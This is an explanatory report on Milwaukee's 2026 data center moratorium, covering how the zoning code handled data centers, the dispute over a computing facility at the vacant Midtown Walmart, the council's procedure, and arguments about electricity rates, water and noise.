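# Milwaukee's 2026 moratorium on data centers

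## Data centers and zoning in Milwaukee

On October 13, 2026, the Common Council, Milwaukee's 15-member legislature, voted 13-0 for a moratorium on data centers, a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving them. Alderwoman Marina Dimitrijevic had begun the push in July, after the permanent rules she was drafting were delayed until the fall, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Will Pursue Data Center Moratorium*. The moratorium covers new data centers of any size and expansions of existing ones. It lasts one year or until the council adopts permanent rules, whichever comes first, Jannene (2026) reported in *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium*. A developer can still ask for a zoning change written for a single site.

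### What a data center is

The Business News' *‘Purely a proactive approach’* (2026) uses Forbes' definition of a data center as a building that runs large numbers of computers "reliably, securely and around the clock." These computers, called servers, store files, process payments, stream video, and train and run AI models. They turn the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs cooling equipment. They also have to keep running when the grid fails, so the building needs backup generators and fuel. Neighbors tend to worry more about this supporting equipment than about the servers. Urban Milwaukee's *Ald. Mark Chambers Attempts To Set Record Straight About Midtown ‘Data Center’* names the cooling equipment and the generators as the two external components that often raise concerns.

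Milwaukee already has several small data centers, many of them in downtown high-rises. Companies commonly built these to store their own data before cloud services took over the job. More recently, a developer, AFS, proposed a 19,000-square-foot data center for the back of a vacant Walmart at Midtown Center, but later dropped the plan. Civic Media (2026) reported that it would use conventional air conditioning and backup generators, and that the proposal compared its noise to that of a standard heating and cooling system. Lafayette Crump, who heads the Department of City Development, told a hearing in June that it would use minimal water or power, according to the Milwaukee City Plan Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Those descriptions came from people who wanted the project approved. The minutes give no figure for its power use, and a non-disclosure agreement kept the operator's name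 from the public.

Hyperscale data centers, at the other end of the range, are very large computing campuses, often built for AI, that can each draw as much power as a city. Vantage Data Centers is building one for OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington, on Lake Michigan north of Milwaukee. *Municipal Regulation of Data Centers* (2026), a briefing for local governments by the Wisconsin law firm Boardman Clark, describes it as a $15 billion, 1.3-gigawatt project on 672 acres. Its power demand is reportedly equal to that of about half a million homes. Vantage bought more land than it plans to build on, over 1,900 acres according to Morales (2026) in *'Really frightening': Milwaukee officials consider data center pause, regulations*. The construction site alone is nearly 45 times the size of the whole Walmart property, which covers about 15 acres including the parking lot, according to AFS's *Midtown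 Center DIZ Overlay Deviation Narrative* (2026).

Water use is a less reliable way to tell the two kinds apart. Civic Media contrasted the Midtown plan with the evaporative cooling of large AI campuses, which uses up water. But the Port Washington campus has a closed loop that recirculates its water, and Boardman Clark puts its consumption at 22,000 gallons a day. To estimate a proposal's water use, a city needs to know its cooling design as well as its floor area.

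Two other hyperscale projects were far along when The Business News listed them in late August 2026. Microsoft had completed a data center in Mount Pleasant, south of Milwaukee, in June and planned expansions. Meta was building one in Beaver Dam, to the northwest. The petition *Ban Large Data Centers and Regulate Smaller Ones in Milwaukee* gives the Meta project's size as 700,000 square feet, a campaigner's figure that deserves some caution.

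A facility like the Midtown one raises mostly local concerns, such as how loud the air handlers are, how often the generators run and how close the nearest house is. A larger campus raises those concerns too, along with others about the electric grid, other customers' bills and public money. Port Washington approved a $458 million tax incremental district for its campus. Such a district uses the growth in property tax from a development to pay for costs connected with it. Voters there responded in spring 2026 by passing a referendum that requires their approval for future districts above $10 million.

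Tanya Fonseca, Milwaukee's planning manager, does not expect a hyperscale campus in the city because it has too little available land. Mid-sized projects are more likely. Civic Media counted 25 data centers in the Milwaukee region, one of them 46,000 square feet, and Jannene points to a developer in Chicago who wants to convert several floors of a historic downtown office building into a data center, with backup generators on the roof. Nobody had proposed a similar project for downtown Milwaukee by the October vote, but the city's rules will mostly have to deal with projects of this kind.

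### How zoning sorts uses

Boardman Clark says zoning is likely the strongest tool a municipality has for regulating data centers. Zoning consists of a map and a text. According to the City of Milwaukee's *Zoning Information*, the map puts every property in a district, and the text sets out what owners in each district may do with their land. Milwaukee has residential, commercial, downtown, industrial and special districts. The Industrial Heavy district is for the most intensive industry.

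The code then assigns each use, district by district, to a route:

- A permitted use is allowed as a matter of right. The owner still has to meet the building and design standards, but no board weighs whether the use belongs there.
- A special use, also called a conditional use, needs approval from the Board of Zoning Appeals, which looks at the individual case. Milwaukee also has an in-between class, the limited use, which is permitted if it meets standards listed in the code and generally needs the board's approval if it doesn't.
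- A use that the district prohibits needs a change to the zoning itself. One way to get it is a detailed planned development, a district written for one site and one set of plans. This takes public hearings and a vote of the Common Council.

The three zoning routes differ in who gets a say. Neighbors of a permitted use may first learn about it when construction starts, while a board reviews a special use and elected officials review a planned development. Dimitrijevic's first draft of the permanent rules used all three, assigning data centers to each by floor area.

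The code can also attach detailed conditions to a use it names, but it had no such list for data centers. Under the City of Milwaukee's *Additions to Milwaukee Code of Ordinances Volume 2* (2024), an applicant who wants to refine petroleum or manufacture explosives must keep the operation at least 200 feet from any property line, put up an eight-foot fence and submit an assessment of the environmental impacts. The health commissioner and the fire and police chiefs must also report on the application. A day care center that needs the board's approval must be at least 500 feet from an adult retail establishment.

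Whether a room full of servers counts as a data center depends on whether it is a principal or an accessory use. A principal use is the main activity on a property, and an accessory use only serves it. A hospital's server room is accessory to the hospital. The same equipment is a principal use in a building that exists to serve outside customers, as the Forest County Potawatomi Community's data center in Milwaukee does. Without this distinction, a rule aimed at data centers would also apply to hospitals, universities and most large offices. The distinction leaves some room for argument, since a company could build a lot of computing capacity on its own campus and call it accessory.

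Sources disagree on whether Wisconsin municipalities can use zoning to prohibit data centers outright. The law firm Boardman Clark writes that they currently can. Two officials in Sheboygan, which passed its own moratorium in July 2026, told The Business News that state statutes rule out a ban because data centers are legal businesses. The law firm's reading probably deserves more weight on a legal question, though neither side cites a case.

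### A use the code did not define

Until the moratorium, Milwaukee's zoning code did not define data centers. Jannene (2026) reports in *Commission Endorses Milwaukee Data Center Moratorium After Fiery Hearing* that Fonseca gave this as the reason for a "stopgap" measure. A week later, Dimitrijevic said that if the city did nothing, data centers would be "basically unregulated," with very little public process.

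*Local Zoning Ordinance Options for CUPs After 2017 Wis Act 67* (2017), a University of Wisconsin guide, explains that a use is not allowed in a zoning district unless the district lists it as permitted or conditional. Under a strict reading, a code that does not list data centers would forbid them everywhere.

Milwaukee's zoning code has a gap because a data center can be classified as another use. As of June 2024, at least two categories could apply. "General office" covers firms that provide data management, and its definition depends on how many car trips come from visitors versus employees, not on generators or cooling. "Substation/distribution equipment" covers facilities that operate or give access to equipment for transmitting voice, data, internet and video. A developer could also emphasize the purpose of the computing, as AFS did when its filing called the Midtown facility "Data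 Processing/Computer Services/Computational Research." It is unclear which category, if any, the city used for its existing data centers.

Madison, the state capital, had the same gap and also filled it with an existing category. The city's *Temporary Data Center Moratorium and Proposed Restrictions* says that data centers have historically been covered by the category "telecommunications centers," which it calls outdated.

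In Milwaukee, city staff decide which zoning use a data center falls under. The Development Center of the Department of Neighborhood Services determines whether a project complies with the code, according to the City of Milwaukee's *DCD Quick Link to the Milwaukee Zoning Code of Ordinances*. If staff place a data center under a permitted use, it can go ahead without a hearing. The Midtown project got a public hearing because its site lies in an overlay, an extra layer of rules on top of the ordinary district. The overlay dates from 2000 and has its own list of permitted uses, and AFS needed permission to depart from that list. On a property without an overlay, the same facility might have drawn much less attention.

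If a city waits for a controversial proposal before defining data centers in its zoning code, the definition may not apply to that proposal. A new zoning rule does not remove a use that began legally, and Boardman Clark warns that a developer can gain a vested right to finish a project under the old rules, typically by applying for a building permit.

The moratorium ordinance supplied the missing definition, which Jannene (2026) summarized in *Milwaukee's Data Center Moratorium Takes Key Step Forward*. A data center is now a facility used primarily to run, or give access to, the computers and networks that carry data, voice, video and other information. The definition includes supporting equipment, such as air handlers, generators, stored fuel, cooling and utility connections. It excludes ordinary server rooms and facilities that serve another principal use on the same property. The wording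 is close to the old entry for distribution equipment, which the drafters may well have used as a starting point. The important additions are the word "primarily," which introduces the principal-use test, and the list of supporting equipment.

### The bodies that decide

To add a definition or any other rule to the zoning code, a council member introduces an ordinance amending its text. The city clerk sends the ordinance to the Zoning Code Technical Committee and the City Plan Commission at the same time. The 2024 code pages describe the steps that follow.

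1. The Zoning Code Technical Committee has four members. The Legislative Reference Bureau, the council's research staff, supplies the chair, and the others come from the Department of City Development, the Department of Neighborhood Services and the City Attorney's Office. It checks whether the proposal is legal and enforceable, whether the city can administer it efficiently and whether it fits the format of the code. The wisdom of the policy is outside its remit. It has 30 days to report, and after that the file can move without it.
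2. The City Plan Commission, an appointed body of seven, holds the public hearing and sends a recommendation. It cannot pass or kill a text change. It may be able to slow one down, though, because the code has no 30-day escape for a missing commission report.
3. The council's Zoning, Neighborhoods and Development Committee (the zoning committee, for short) takes both reports and makes its own recommendation to the full council.
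4. The Common Council approves the change, rejects it or sends it back to the committee. Most changes need a simple majority. A "down zoning," which in Wisconsin law means a change that reduces the permitted uses or the density of land, needs two-thirds of all the members, or 10 of Milwaukee's 15. Thirteen votes were enough for the moratorium under either rule.

A planned development changes the zoning map instead of the zoning text, and the technical committee is not involved. The public gets more chances to speak. The City Plan Commission and the zoning committee each hold a hearing, and the city must notify owners of property within 200 feet before the second one.

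The sources are less clear about the mayor's role. The zoning code's procedure ends with the council's vote, but Hoodline's *Milwaukee panel slams the brakes on big data center builds* (2026) reports that a change also needs the mayor's approval. Dimitrijevic named the mayor among those who might ask for revisions to the permanent rules. Mayor Cavalier Johnson supported the moratorium, so the question of what happens when the mayor and council disagree did not arise.

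Once a rule is in force, the Department of Neighborhood Services enforces it, mainly through permits. At the Midtown hearing, John Cunningham, a department official, said the department can refuse a certificate of occupancy, issue orders, take the owner to court or revoke permits.

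## What led to the July 2026 push

Dimitrijevic began working on data center rules in 2025, while developers were proposing very large AI projects in smaller Wisconsin communities. Milwaukee's first dispute began in May 2026 over a data center project at a vacant Walmart, a kind of project her draft rules were not designed to cover.

### From a pause to permanent rules

On December 19, 2025, Jannene (2025) reported in *Alderwoman Seeks To Regulate Data Centers in Milwaukee* that Alderwoman Dimitrijevic's proposal would start with a "pause" on local development. Dimitrijevic introduced legislation for a pause on March 3, 2026. Her press release, *Council adopts legislation in opposition to We Energies’ 75/25 plan* (Dimitrijevic, 2026), described a pause on large-scale construction that would give the city time to write standards. Most of the release concerned electricity rates for data centers,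 on which the council took a position the same day. Jannene reported that Dimitrijevic said on the council floor that she was not there to argue whether AI was good or bad, and asked for transparency.

The proposed pause then went almost five months without action. It is on the zoning committee's agenda for July 28 as file 251924, with four sponsors and a title that covers data centers in general, not only large ones (City of Milwaukee, 2026).

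Meanwhile, Dimitrijevic had turned to permanent regulations, file 260142, which became public in May. She told Urban Milwaukee in July that she had originally wanted to go straight to permanent rules and had developed the moratorium as a backup. That account is hard to reconcile with the dates, since she was calling for a pause in December and had introduced one by March. Legal advice may explain her shift to permanent regulations. Jannene (2026) reported in *6-Hour Showdown Over Midtown Walmart Ends In No Decision* that by late June the City Attorney had told the council it could not impose a moratorium.

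The permanent rules moved quickly at first. On June 15 the Zoning Code Technical Committee advanced them after a six-minute meeting, according to Hoodline. The Milwaukee City Plan Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June 29, printed on June 18, scheduled a hearing on the rules for 1:45 p.m. and one on the Walmart project for 2:00. The hearing on the rules did not take place that day, and the commissioners spent most of the afternoon debating Walmart's computing facility without first considering general rules for such facilities.

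### The Walmart deal

In January 2016, Walmart left its 160,000-square-foot building at 5825 W. Hope Ave. in the Midtown Center shopping complex. Affordable Family Storage (AFS) bought the site in 2022 and wanted to use the building for self-storage. The City Plan Commission rejected that plan in 2023 at the request of the area's alderman, Mark Chambers Jr., and the Department of City Development.

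AFS came back in 2026 with a better offer. The city would get a long-term lease on the front 51,000 square feet for $1, with room for a library branch and another community tenant. A housing developer, Gorman & Company, would build about 200 affordable apartments on the parking lot. AFS would put its storage units in the back. *Midtown Walmart Redevelopment Drops 'Data Center' Plan* (Jannene, 2026) reports that AFS added a 19,000-square-foot computing facility to the plan after the two sides had agreed on the front of the building. Chambers later complained about the late addition.

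The computing facility was supposed to help pay for the rest of the development. Addison Lathers, a real estate reporter interviewed in WUWM's *City tables decision on Midtown Center development, July deadline looms* (2026), pointed out that AFS was offering the library lease and the apartment land for a dollar each. Storage and computing could support such a deal because neither needs much foot traffic, and the site had little. AFS Milwaukee's *Deviation Narrative* (2026), a filing with the city, called the two uses "critical for the project's financial viability."

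The site's overlay allowed neither use (Milwaukee City Plan Commission, *Notice of Public Hearing*, 2026), so AFS needed the commission's permission for both. The commission's vote on the request was final, not advisory.

The commission was due to consider the request in May. Then the Sherman Park Community Association circulated an image of a data center campus covering the whole 663,000-square-foot Walmart property. Urban Milwaukee calculated that the actual facility would have been only slightly larger than the letter "R" in the word "Center" on that image. The association took the image down, but on May 14 Chambers announced that the commission would not hear the request the following week, saying residents had not received "nearly enough information."

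City officials responded partly by disputing the term "data center." A City Hall source told the Milwaukee Courier, in a story carried by Milwaukee Black Media (2026), that neither the developer nor the city had used the term for the filing. Milwaukee Black Media's *Property owner insists he is not building a data center* (2026) reports that Trent Overhue, the co-owner of AFS, answered "No" when asked directly whether he was building one, and said the facility was solely for research.

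The company's own filing makes that distinction look weak. In it, the company describes servers with graphics processors, liquid cooling, backup power and generators, and says that facilities of this type "train or test models" as well as run simulations. The possible clients included hospitals and universities, but also banks and government groups. The filing also lists existing Milwaukee data centers as "similar facilities." The developer and the city were right, however, that the project differed in scale from the campuses in Port Washington and Mount Pleasant.

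It was less clear who would run the facility. The minutes of the June 29 hearing refer to an unnamed operator covered by a nondisclosure agreement. But in Urban Milwaukee's *It’s Not a Data Center, Developer Says of Midtown Walmart Project*, Overhue said that AFS itself would operate the cooling and power equipment, while tenants would run their own computers. He would not name the first tenant but said it worked in medical research. The agreement probably covered the tenant's identity, though residents had no way to check that.

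### How much power, noise and work

The filing listed a maximum utility capacity of 10 megawatts, of which the computers would use about 7. Ten megawatts is less than 1% of the 1.3 gigawatts planned for the Port Washington campus, but by the ratio usually quoted for that campus, it is as much as nearly 4,000 homes use.

Officials and reporters tended to understate how much power the facility would use. Lathers said it would consume about as much as the former Walmart. That seems too low given Overhue's figures. The building had electrical service of roughly 3 megawatts, and he expected the facility to draw 9 to 10 in total. He said AFS would expand the service to 7 megawatts, which would cover the computers but not their cooling. None of the public descriptions explained the gap between the planned service and the expected draw.

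Milwaukee limits sound at the lot line to 60 decibels by day and 50 at night. AFS expected 55 to 70 decibels around its outdoor coolers without screening, and 45 to 50 at nearby property lines with an engineered wall. Even if the wall worked as designed, the facility's noise could have reached the night limit.

The claim that a closed loop with dry coolers would use less than about 5 gallons of water a day was stronger, and nobody produced a competing estimate. AFS expected about 15 jobs, with two or three people on site per shift.

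### The hearing of June 29

AFS and the city held three open houses in June. The commission then took up the project at a meeting that ran from 1:32 to 8:38 p.m.

Crump, the city development commissioner, argued that the commission should judge the facility by its use, size and impact. His staff recommended approval with 12 conditions, including engineering reports on sound, water and energy. Overhue described round-the-clock staffing and a biomedical focus. Chambers called the storage and computing uses a necessary compromise to fund the housing and the library.

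The Milwaukee City Plan Commission recorded 39 speakers against the project and 6 in favor. The opponents' complaints were of several different kinds:

- They expected the facility to worsen noise, flooding and traffic, to strain the grid and to raise electric bills.
- They said AFS had disclosed too little about its operations. Some had heard the facility described as defense work and others as biomedical research.
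- They objected that the housing and the library depended on approval of the storage and computing uses.
- They saw an out-of-state company seeking profit from a Black, Brown and low-income neighborhood while creating few local jobs.

The supporters said the plan would end blight at Midtown, and that the server room was small.

The number of speakers is not a reliable measure of public opinion. Many of the opponents belonged to the Party for Socialism and Liberation, whose members had also attended the open houses in large numbers, and Chambers said he would not decide on the basis of "the loudest voices in the room." But the opponents also included Sherman Park and Metcalfe Park neighborhood groups and an alderman, Peter Burgelis, a sponsor of the draft data center rules. When Burgelis asked what the city would do if the facility failed a sound study, Fonseca replied that the Department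 of Neighborhood Services would withhold permits. Another council member, Sharlen Moore, objected for a reason unrelated to computing, saying that her district would lose its library to the Walmart site.

Opponents asked for a full environmental review, regular reporting of water and power use, and a 24-month moratorium while the city wrote its legislation. Chambers responded to the moratorium request by citing the City Attorney's advice. The commissioners discussed a moratorium anyway, though they had no power to enact one.

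The commissioners then struggled to find a motion that could pass. Commissioner Willie Smith moved to approve the project with the 12 staff conditions and several more, including an independent study of similar AFS facilities at the developer's expense. The nearest was in Springfield, Missouri, and Crump said his department had no budget for a visit and was not sure how it would judge success or failure. Nobody seconded the motion. Smith's next motion, to hold the matter for a third-party review and a solar assessment, failed 2-4 with one abstention. The commission then voted 7-0 to hold the files, without telling AFS or the city what should change.

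The delay put the housing at risk. Gorman had to break ground by July 31 to keep its state-awarded tax credits, or seek an extension that Crump said would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### AFS gives up the computing facility

AFS submitted a revised plan without the computing facility on July 1, two days after the hearing, and Chambers made the change public on July 6. In his statement, *Developer agrees to remove computing facility from Midtown Center project*, Chambers (2026) credited the public sessions and testimony and conceded that the city would lose potential tax revenue. The housing deadline surely also mattered, since another inconclusive hearing could have ended the deal.

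On July 20 the Milwaukee City Plan Commission approved the revised plan 6-0 without taking new testimony. The plan allowed AFS to use the full 108,000 square feet at the back for storage. The commission attached conditions to keep the company from building the storage and neglecting the rest. The city will not issue permits for the storage until AFS has transferred the housing land and Gorman has applied for construction permits. The front of the building also needs a binding lease or lease option. By December the site also had a community tenant, according to *Community Tenant Revealed for Midtown Walmart Redevelopment* (Jannene, 2026).

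The project kept the apartments, the library and the $1 lease without the computing facility, so the facility was not as necessary as its backers had said. But Crump said the computing use would have produced three to five times as much property tax per square foot as storage, and Overhue called its removal a "major loss" for his firm, as Jannene (2026) reported in *Midtown Walmart Redevelopment Wins Approval After Contentious Fight*.

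### Why the draft rules would have missed it

The regulations pending that summer would not have stopped the project. AFS had applied in April, before the rules became public, so they would not have covered it. The facility was also 1,000 square feet below the draft's lowest threshold of 20,000 square feet. A data center up to that size could go ahead without a legislative hearing if it had closed-loop cooling and met the city's noise rules, and AFS was promising both.

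Jannene reported that the pending rules would have permitted the facility, but the draft allowed small data centers only in industrial districts, and the Walmart site is in a business district. A later applicant with the same plan might therefore have been rejected because of the location. It is unclear whether the commission's permission under the overlay would have overcome that problem.

But the draft rules would not have required a hearing for the same facility on eligible industrial land, even though the Midtown proposal drew 39 opponents to its hearing. Fonseca told the commission that her staff's conditions for Midtown were stricter than the proposed rules, so the facility would also have faced weaker safeguards on industrial land.

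Floor area is a poor guide to how much electricity a data center uses. Overhue planned to fit 7 megawatts of computing into a room of less than 10,000 square feet, which is more than 700 watts per square foot. The draft would have allowed data centers of up to 60,000 square feet without a site-specific zoning change. At the overall power density of the Midtown plan, a building that size could draw more than 30 megawatts.

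Other cities have set different size thresholds. A draft ordinance from the City of Little Rock, Arkansas, counts a data center as "major" if it exceeds either 25,000 square feet or 5 megawatts, so the Midtown facility would have qualified on power alone. The City of Savannah, Georgia, drew up a moratorium for data centers with an electrical capacity of 10 megawatts or more, the same figure AFS gave as its maximum. The City of Madison's *Proposal to Establish a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers in Madison* also uses floor area but sets a lower threshold, applying to data centers above 10,000 square feet.

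A power threshold would not have settled the Midtown dispute either. A developer can trim a project to 9.9 megawatts as easily as to 19,900 square feet. Much of the testimony was also about secrecy, outreach and the choice of neighborhood, and addressing those complaints would require some public process even for small projects. The moratorium the council eventually passed has no minimum size, plausibly because of Midtown, although Dimitrijevic was already seeking a pause before the dispute began.

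### The rules come off the July 20 agenda

The permanent regulations were item 6 on the agenda for the July 20 meeting where the commission settled the Walmart plan. The city removed them from the agenda on July 16, according to the Milwaukee City Plan Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

To protect neighborhoods, Dimitrijevic had rewritten the draft to allow data centers only on Industrial Heavy land instead of in all industrial districts, which cut the number of potential sites from about 2,400 to about 600. She had talked with council members and advocacy groups and looked at where the city's industrial land lies. Some council districts have far more than others, and hers ranked near the top. The City Attorney's Office decided that so large a change required new public notice, which left neighborhoods without any rules for longer.

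By late July the proposed rules had eight sponsors, a majority of the 15-member council, including Chambers, who had backed the Midtown project, and Moore, who had joined since the June agenda. But the council was about to begin its August recess, and Dimitrijevic did not want to ask the commission to consider the rules during the break. She expected the next commission hearing on September 28 and a council vote no earlier than October 13. Until then, developers could keep applying under the old code, as AFS had done.

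## Whether to pause: the arguments and their evidence

In late July 2026, Milwaukee had drafted rules for data centers but could not adopt them before October, and its zoning code might allow a data center to open without a hearing. The Common Council could halt new projects until the rules were ready, try to finish the rules sooner without a halt, or make data centers a special use, so that the Board of Zoning Appeals would judge each one.

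### Pause, regulate or decide case by case

Dimitrijevic told Urban Milwaukee that without a pause, developers could submit proposals before the council had rules for them. The risk was real because Wisconsin law protects developers from later rules if they apply early enough.

She and Alderman Russell Stamper II made a broader case in *Why We Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers*, a July 27 op-ed in Urban Milwaukee. Their districts include some of the city's highest and lowest property values, and they argued that residents of both should help write the rules. They pointed to Port Washington, where they had seen residents removed from public meetings and where a lawsuit now alleges harm from noise. They wrote that a pause would give residents, businesses, unions and utilities time to agree on a framework, and called it "pro-democracy" rather than anti-business.

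The op-ed says its authors do not oppose AI, but it urges every unit of government to do what it can to slow data center development because the extra demand for power raises greenhouse gas emissions. That is an argument for fewer data centers, and spending a year writing rules would not address it. Opponents of the moratorium therefore had some reason to suspect that its sponsors wanted more than a temporary pause.

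Two business groups opposed the moratorium in letters that Jannene quoted in his report on the September 28 hearing. Andrew Davis of the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce, the regional chamber, asked the council to "act promptly" through its existing review process and set clear, enforceable standards. He warned that a moratorium would sacrifice growth, jobs and the region's competitiveness. Chris Mambu Rasch of Building Advantage, a construction industry group, preferred special use review, arguing that it would let a board weigh grid capacity, noise, sustainability and neighborhood fit without shutting out good projects.

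The Wisconsin Institute for Law and Liberty (WILL), a conservative law and policy group, made the most detailed case against moratoriums in general. *Data Centers Don’t Require a Moratorium. They Require Leadership* calls a moratorium "the deliberate avoidance" of a decision. WILL wants local governments to set up clear reviews, hold developers to specific standards and then decide. It also argues that the United States needs data centers to stay ahead of China in AI, but that has little bearing on where Milwaukee should put a mid-sized one. WILL sometimes criticizes the industry too, and is fighting a utility's attempt to take private land in Ozaukee County for data center infrastructure.

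Other cities have moved to regulate data centers without pausing them first. Menomonie, in western Wisconsin, adopted data center regulations in January 2026 after activists blocked a $1.6 billion proposal, according to WisPolitics' *Data center moratoriums on the rise*. Jefferson, in the southeast, was due to take up zoning amendments the day after Menomonie's vote, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Wisconsin cities regulating data centers as lawmakers consider statewide rules*. In July the council in Columbus, Ohio, proposed regulations and ruled out a moratorium. More than a dozen residents said at a hearing that this wasn't enough, and many asked for a moratorium, according to WYSU's *Columbus City Council to pursue data center regulations instead of ban* (2026).

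Milwaukee had been trying to regulate data centers directly since May, but the draft rules had still not had their own hearing when Davis's letter came up at the September hearing. His advice was reasonable, but he didn't say what should happen to applications that arrived while the rules were pending.

Mambu Rasch's proposal addressed that problem better. The code did not define data centers, so the council would first have had to amend it, through the same bodies that reviewed the moratorium. But a short amendment making every data center a special use could probably have passed about as quickly as the moratorium, and it would have guaranteed a hearing. However, the board would have had no standards written for data centers, such as how far a generator should be from a house.

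### Electricity bills and new power plants

We Energies, the utility that serves Milwaukee, also serves the Microsoft campus in Mount Pleasant and the Vantage campus in Port Washington. Those two sites could double the utility's electricity demand by 2030, and We Energies is preparing to spend $19.3 billion on new generation over five years, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *State Regulators Change We Energies’ Data Center Rates to Protect Customers* (2026). The dispute is over who will pay for the new plants, especially if the data centers use less power than expected.

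In March 2025 We Energies asked state regulators to approve a special tariff, a set of rates and terms, for customers with demand above 500 megawatts. Under one option, a data center would have paid 75% of the cost of a new power plant. Other customers would have paid the remaining 25%, plus fuel, in exchange for revenue from selling spare power when demand was high. For a $1 billion plant, households and ordinary businesses would have paid $250 million of the cost, with an uncertain return.

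The Common Council voted unanimously on March 3, 2026, to oppose We Energies' data center plan and to demand that data centers pay 100% of their costs. Dimitrijevic argued that some planned campuses might never be built, that We Energies would build much of the infrastructure anyway, and that developers could keep projects just under the threshold (Jannene, 2026, *Council Opposes We Energies Data Center Plan*). According to Dimitrijevic's press release, the regulators' own auditor had similarly warned in testimony that other customers could still be paying for plants and fuel if data centers used less power than expected or left the state. WEC Energy Group, the utility's parent company, lists lower demand from data centers and unrecovered investment among the risks in its *Form 10-K* (2026). Companies put almost every conceivable risk in these filings, though, so the listing is weak evidence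 of how likely these risks are.

We Energies replied that customers would be worse off without a special tariff. Richard Stasik, a vice president at the utility, testified that even the original plan would save customers $1.5 billion compared with charging data centers as ordinary industrial customers, according to VernonReporter's *Wisconsin regulators*. The utility had also offered to lower the threshold to 250 megawatts.

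On April 24 the regulators approved the tariff but changed it in the critics' favor. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026) lists the main changes:

- The commission removed the 75% option, so very large customers must pay the full cost of the generation that serves them.
- It lowered the threshold to 100 megawatts. Customers above that level have to join the tariff.
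- It extended the minimum contract from 10 years to 15.

Each of these customers must sign up for enough generation, existing or new, to cover its peak demand. The council got most of what it had asked for. But the commission had also received more than 2,000 public comments, so it is hard to say how much the city's resolution mattered.

The decision only partly dealt with transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry power to the campuses. Commissioner Marcus Hawkins said existing customers would likely pay $63 million by 2027 for transmission that data centers need, and close to $100 million by 2028. Federal regulators have much of the authority over those charges. We Energies said after the vote that no costs of serving data centers would shift to other customers, which appears to conflict with Hawkins's figures.

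A moratorium in Milwaukee can't do much about these costs. They come mostly from campuses outside the city, and city residents pay We Energies' rates wherever the utility's large customers are. A Milwaukee data center below 100 megawatts would pay ordinary industrial rates, which by Stasik's account don't recover enough from data centers, but the city does not set electric rates. Cassie Steiner of the Sierra Club told reporters that smaller data centers pose "the same level of risk." That seems overstated for a 10-megawatt facility like the one at Midtown, which would be unlikely to need its own power plant. Concern about bills is a weak reason to change the zoning code, though it was a good reason for the council to intervene in the rate case.

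### The 23% rate increase

During the March debate, Dimitrijevic said electric rates had risen 9.2% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, and that increases of 6.9% and 3.3% were pending for 2025 and 2026. She put the total at 23%, which is correct when the increases are compounded (1.092 × 1.023 × 1.069 × 1.033 = 1.234). Their simple sum is 21.7%.

Her arithmetic was right, but her individual figures differ from the approved increases. Regulators allowed 8.8% for 2023, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Regulators Approve 8.8% Electric Rate Increase For We Energies* (2022), and 2.5% for 2024, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *State regulators approve electric rate increases, reduce utility profits*. The last two increases were no longer pending in March 2026, because the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Final Decision* (2024) had set them fifteen months earlier, at 4.17% for 2025 and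 a cumulative 8.69% by 2026. Her figures may date from before that decision.

| Year | Dimitrijevic's figure | Approved increase, all customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| 2024 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2025 | 6.9% | 4.17% |
| 2026 | 3.3% | about 4.3% |
| Compounded | 23.4% | about 21% |

Dimitrijevic's total understated the increase for households. Residential customers had an 11% increase in 2023 (Urban Milwaukee, *Double-Digit Rate Hike for We Energies Customers*), and the 2024 increase brought their bills to about 14% above 2022 (Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, *PSC to We Energies*). Wisconsin Public Radio reported a further 12.38% over 2025 and 2026 for an average residential customer. Together these increases come to about 28%. The Citizens Utility Board puts the rise in a typical bill from 2022 to 2026 at 33%, a figure cited in *Regulators Scale Back Rate Hikes for We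 Energies, Wisconsin Public Service* (Schulz, 2026). The difference may come from charges outside these rate decisions.

There is no good evidence that data centers caused any of the four rate increases. We Energies attributed the first largely to solar, wind and battery projects and to strengthening the grid. For the 2024 increase, it cited investments that regulators had already approved. In Business Madison's *PSC approves rate hikes for We Energies, Wisconsin Public Service* attributes the 2025 and 2026 increases to tree trimming and the construction of renewable and natural gas plants. Some of the gas construction could have been in anticipation of data center demand, but Microsoft did not finish its first Mount Pleasant facility until June 2026.

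The link to data centers is more plausible for the next rate increases. In April, We Energies asked for higher rates in 2027 and 2028 and said the increases were partly for new generation for data centers. On November 5, regulators approved increases of 3.9% for 2027 and 3.5% for 2028, less than the utility wanted. A company spokesperson said the decision kept other customers from paying data center costs. Schulz reported that a typical household's bill will rise by $7 to $8 a month in 2027 and another $6 to $7 in 2028.

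These amounts matter in Milwaukee because many low-income households there spend 15% to 20% of their income on energy, compared with a national median of about 3%, according to a 2021 report quoted in Dimitrijevic's press release.

### Water, noise and generator exhaust

Opponents of a pause have the stronger figures on water. WILL puts projected use at the Microsoft campus at 8.4 million gallons a year, compared with 25 to 35 million for irrigating an 18-hole golf course. Projected use at Port Washington is about 8 million gallons a year. But WILL also says a traditional large data center could use up to 100 million gallons, so the low figures depend on the cooling system, and Milwaukee's code did not require a particular kind. A rule requiring closed-loop cooling would solve most of the problem.

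Closed-loop cooling systems can make noise worse, because they still have to release heat outdoors. The Midtown plan used almost no water but needed a wall to quiet its outdoor coolers.

WILL accepts that noise is a legitimate concern and says zoning, setbacks and construction standards can deal with it. That is probably right, but Milwaukee had not yet written those standards for data centers, although its general noise limits did apply to them.

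The best local evidence comes from the Forest County Potawatomi Community's data center on W. Highland Boulevard, which has operated since 2013. Alderman Robert Bauman told the zoning committee that owner-occupied homes stand 20 feet away and that there had "never been a complaint," Jannene reported. At the September hearing, the facility's general manager, Ryan Brooks, said it was modest in scale, solar powered and served about 80 customers. Bauman was speaking from memory rather than from a check of complaint records, and city records had earlier listed him as offering an exemption for the facility. Thirteen years beside houses is decent evidence that a modest data center can operate without disturbing its neighbors, but much weaker evidence about a room packed with AI processors. Brooks supported the moratorium, although an operator already in business has less to lose from a halt on new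 data centers.

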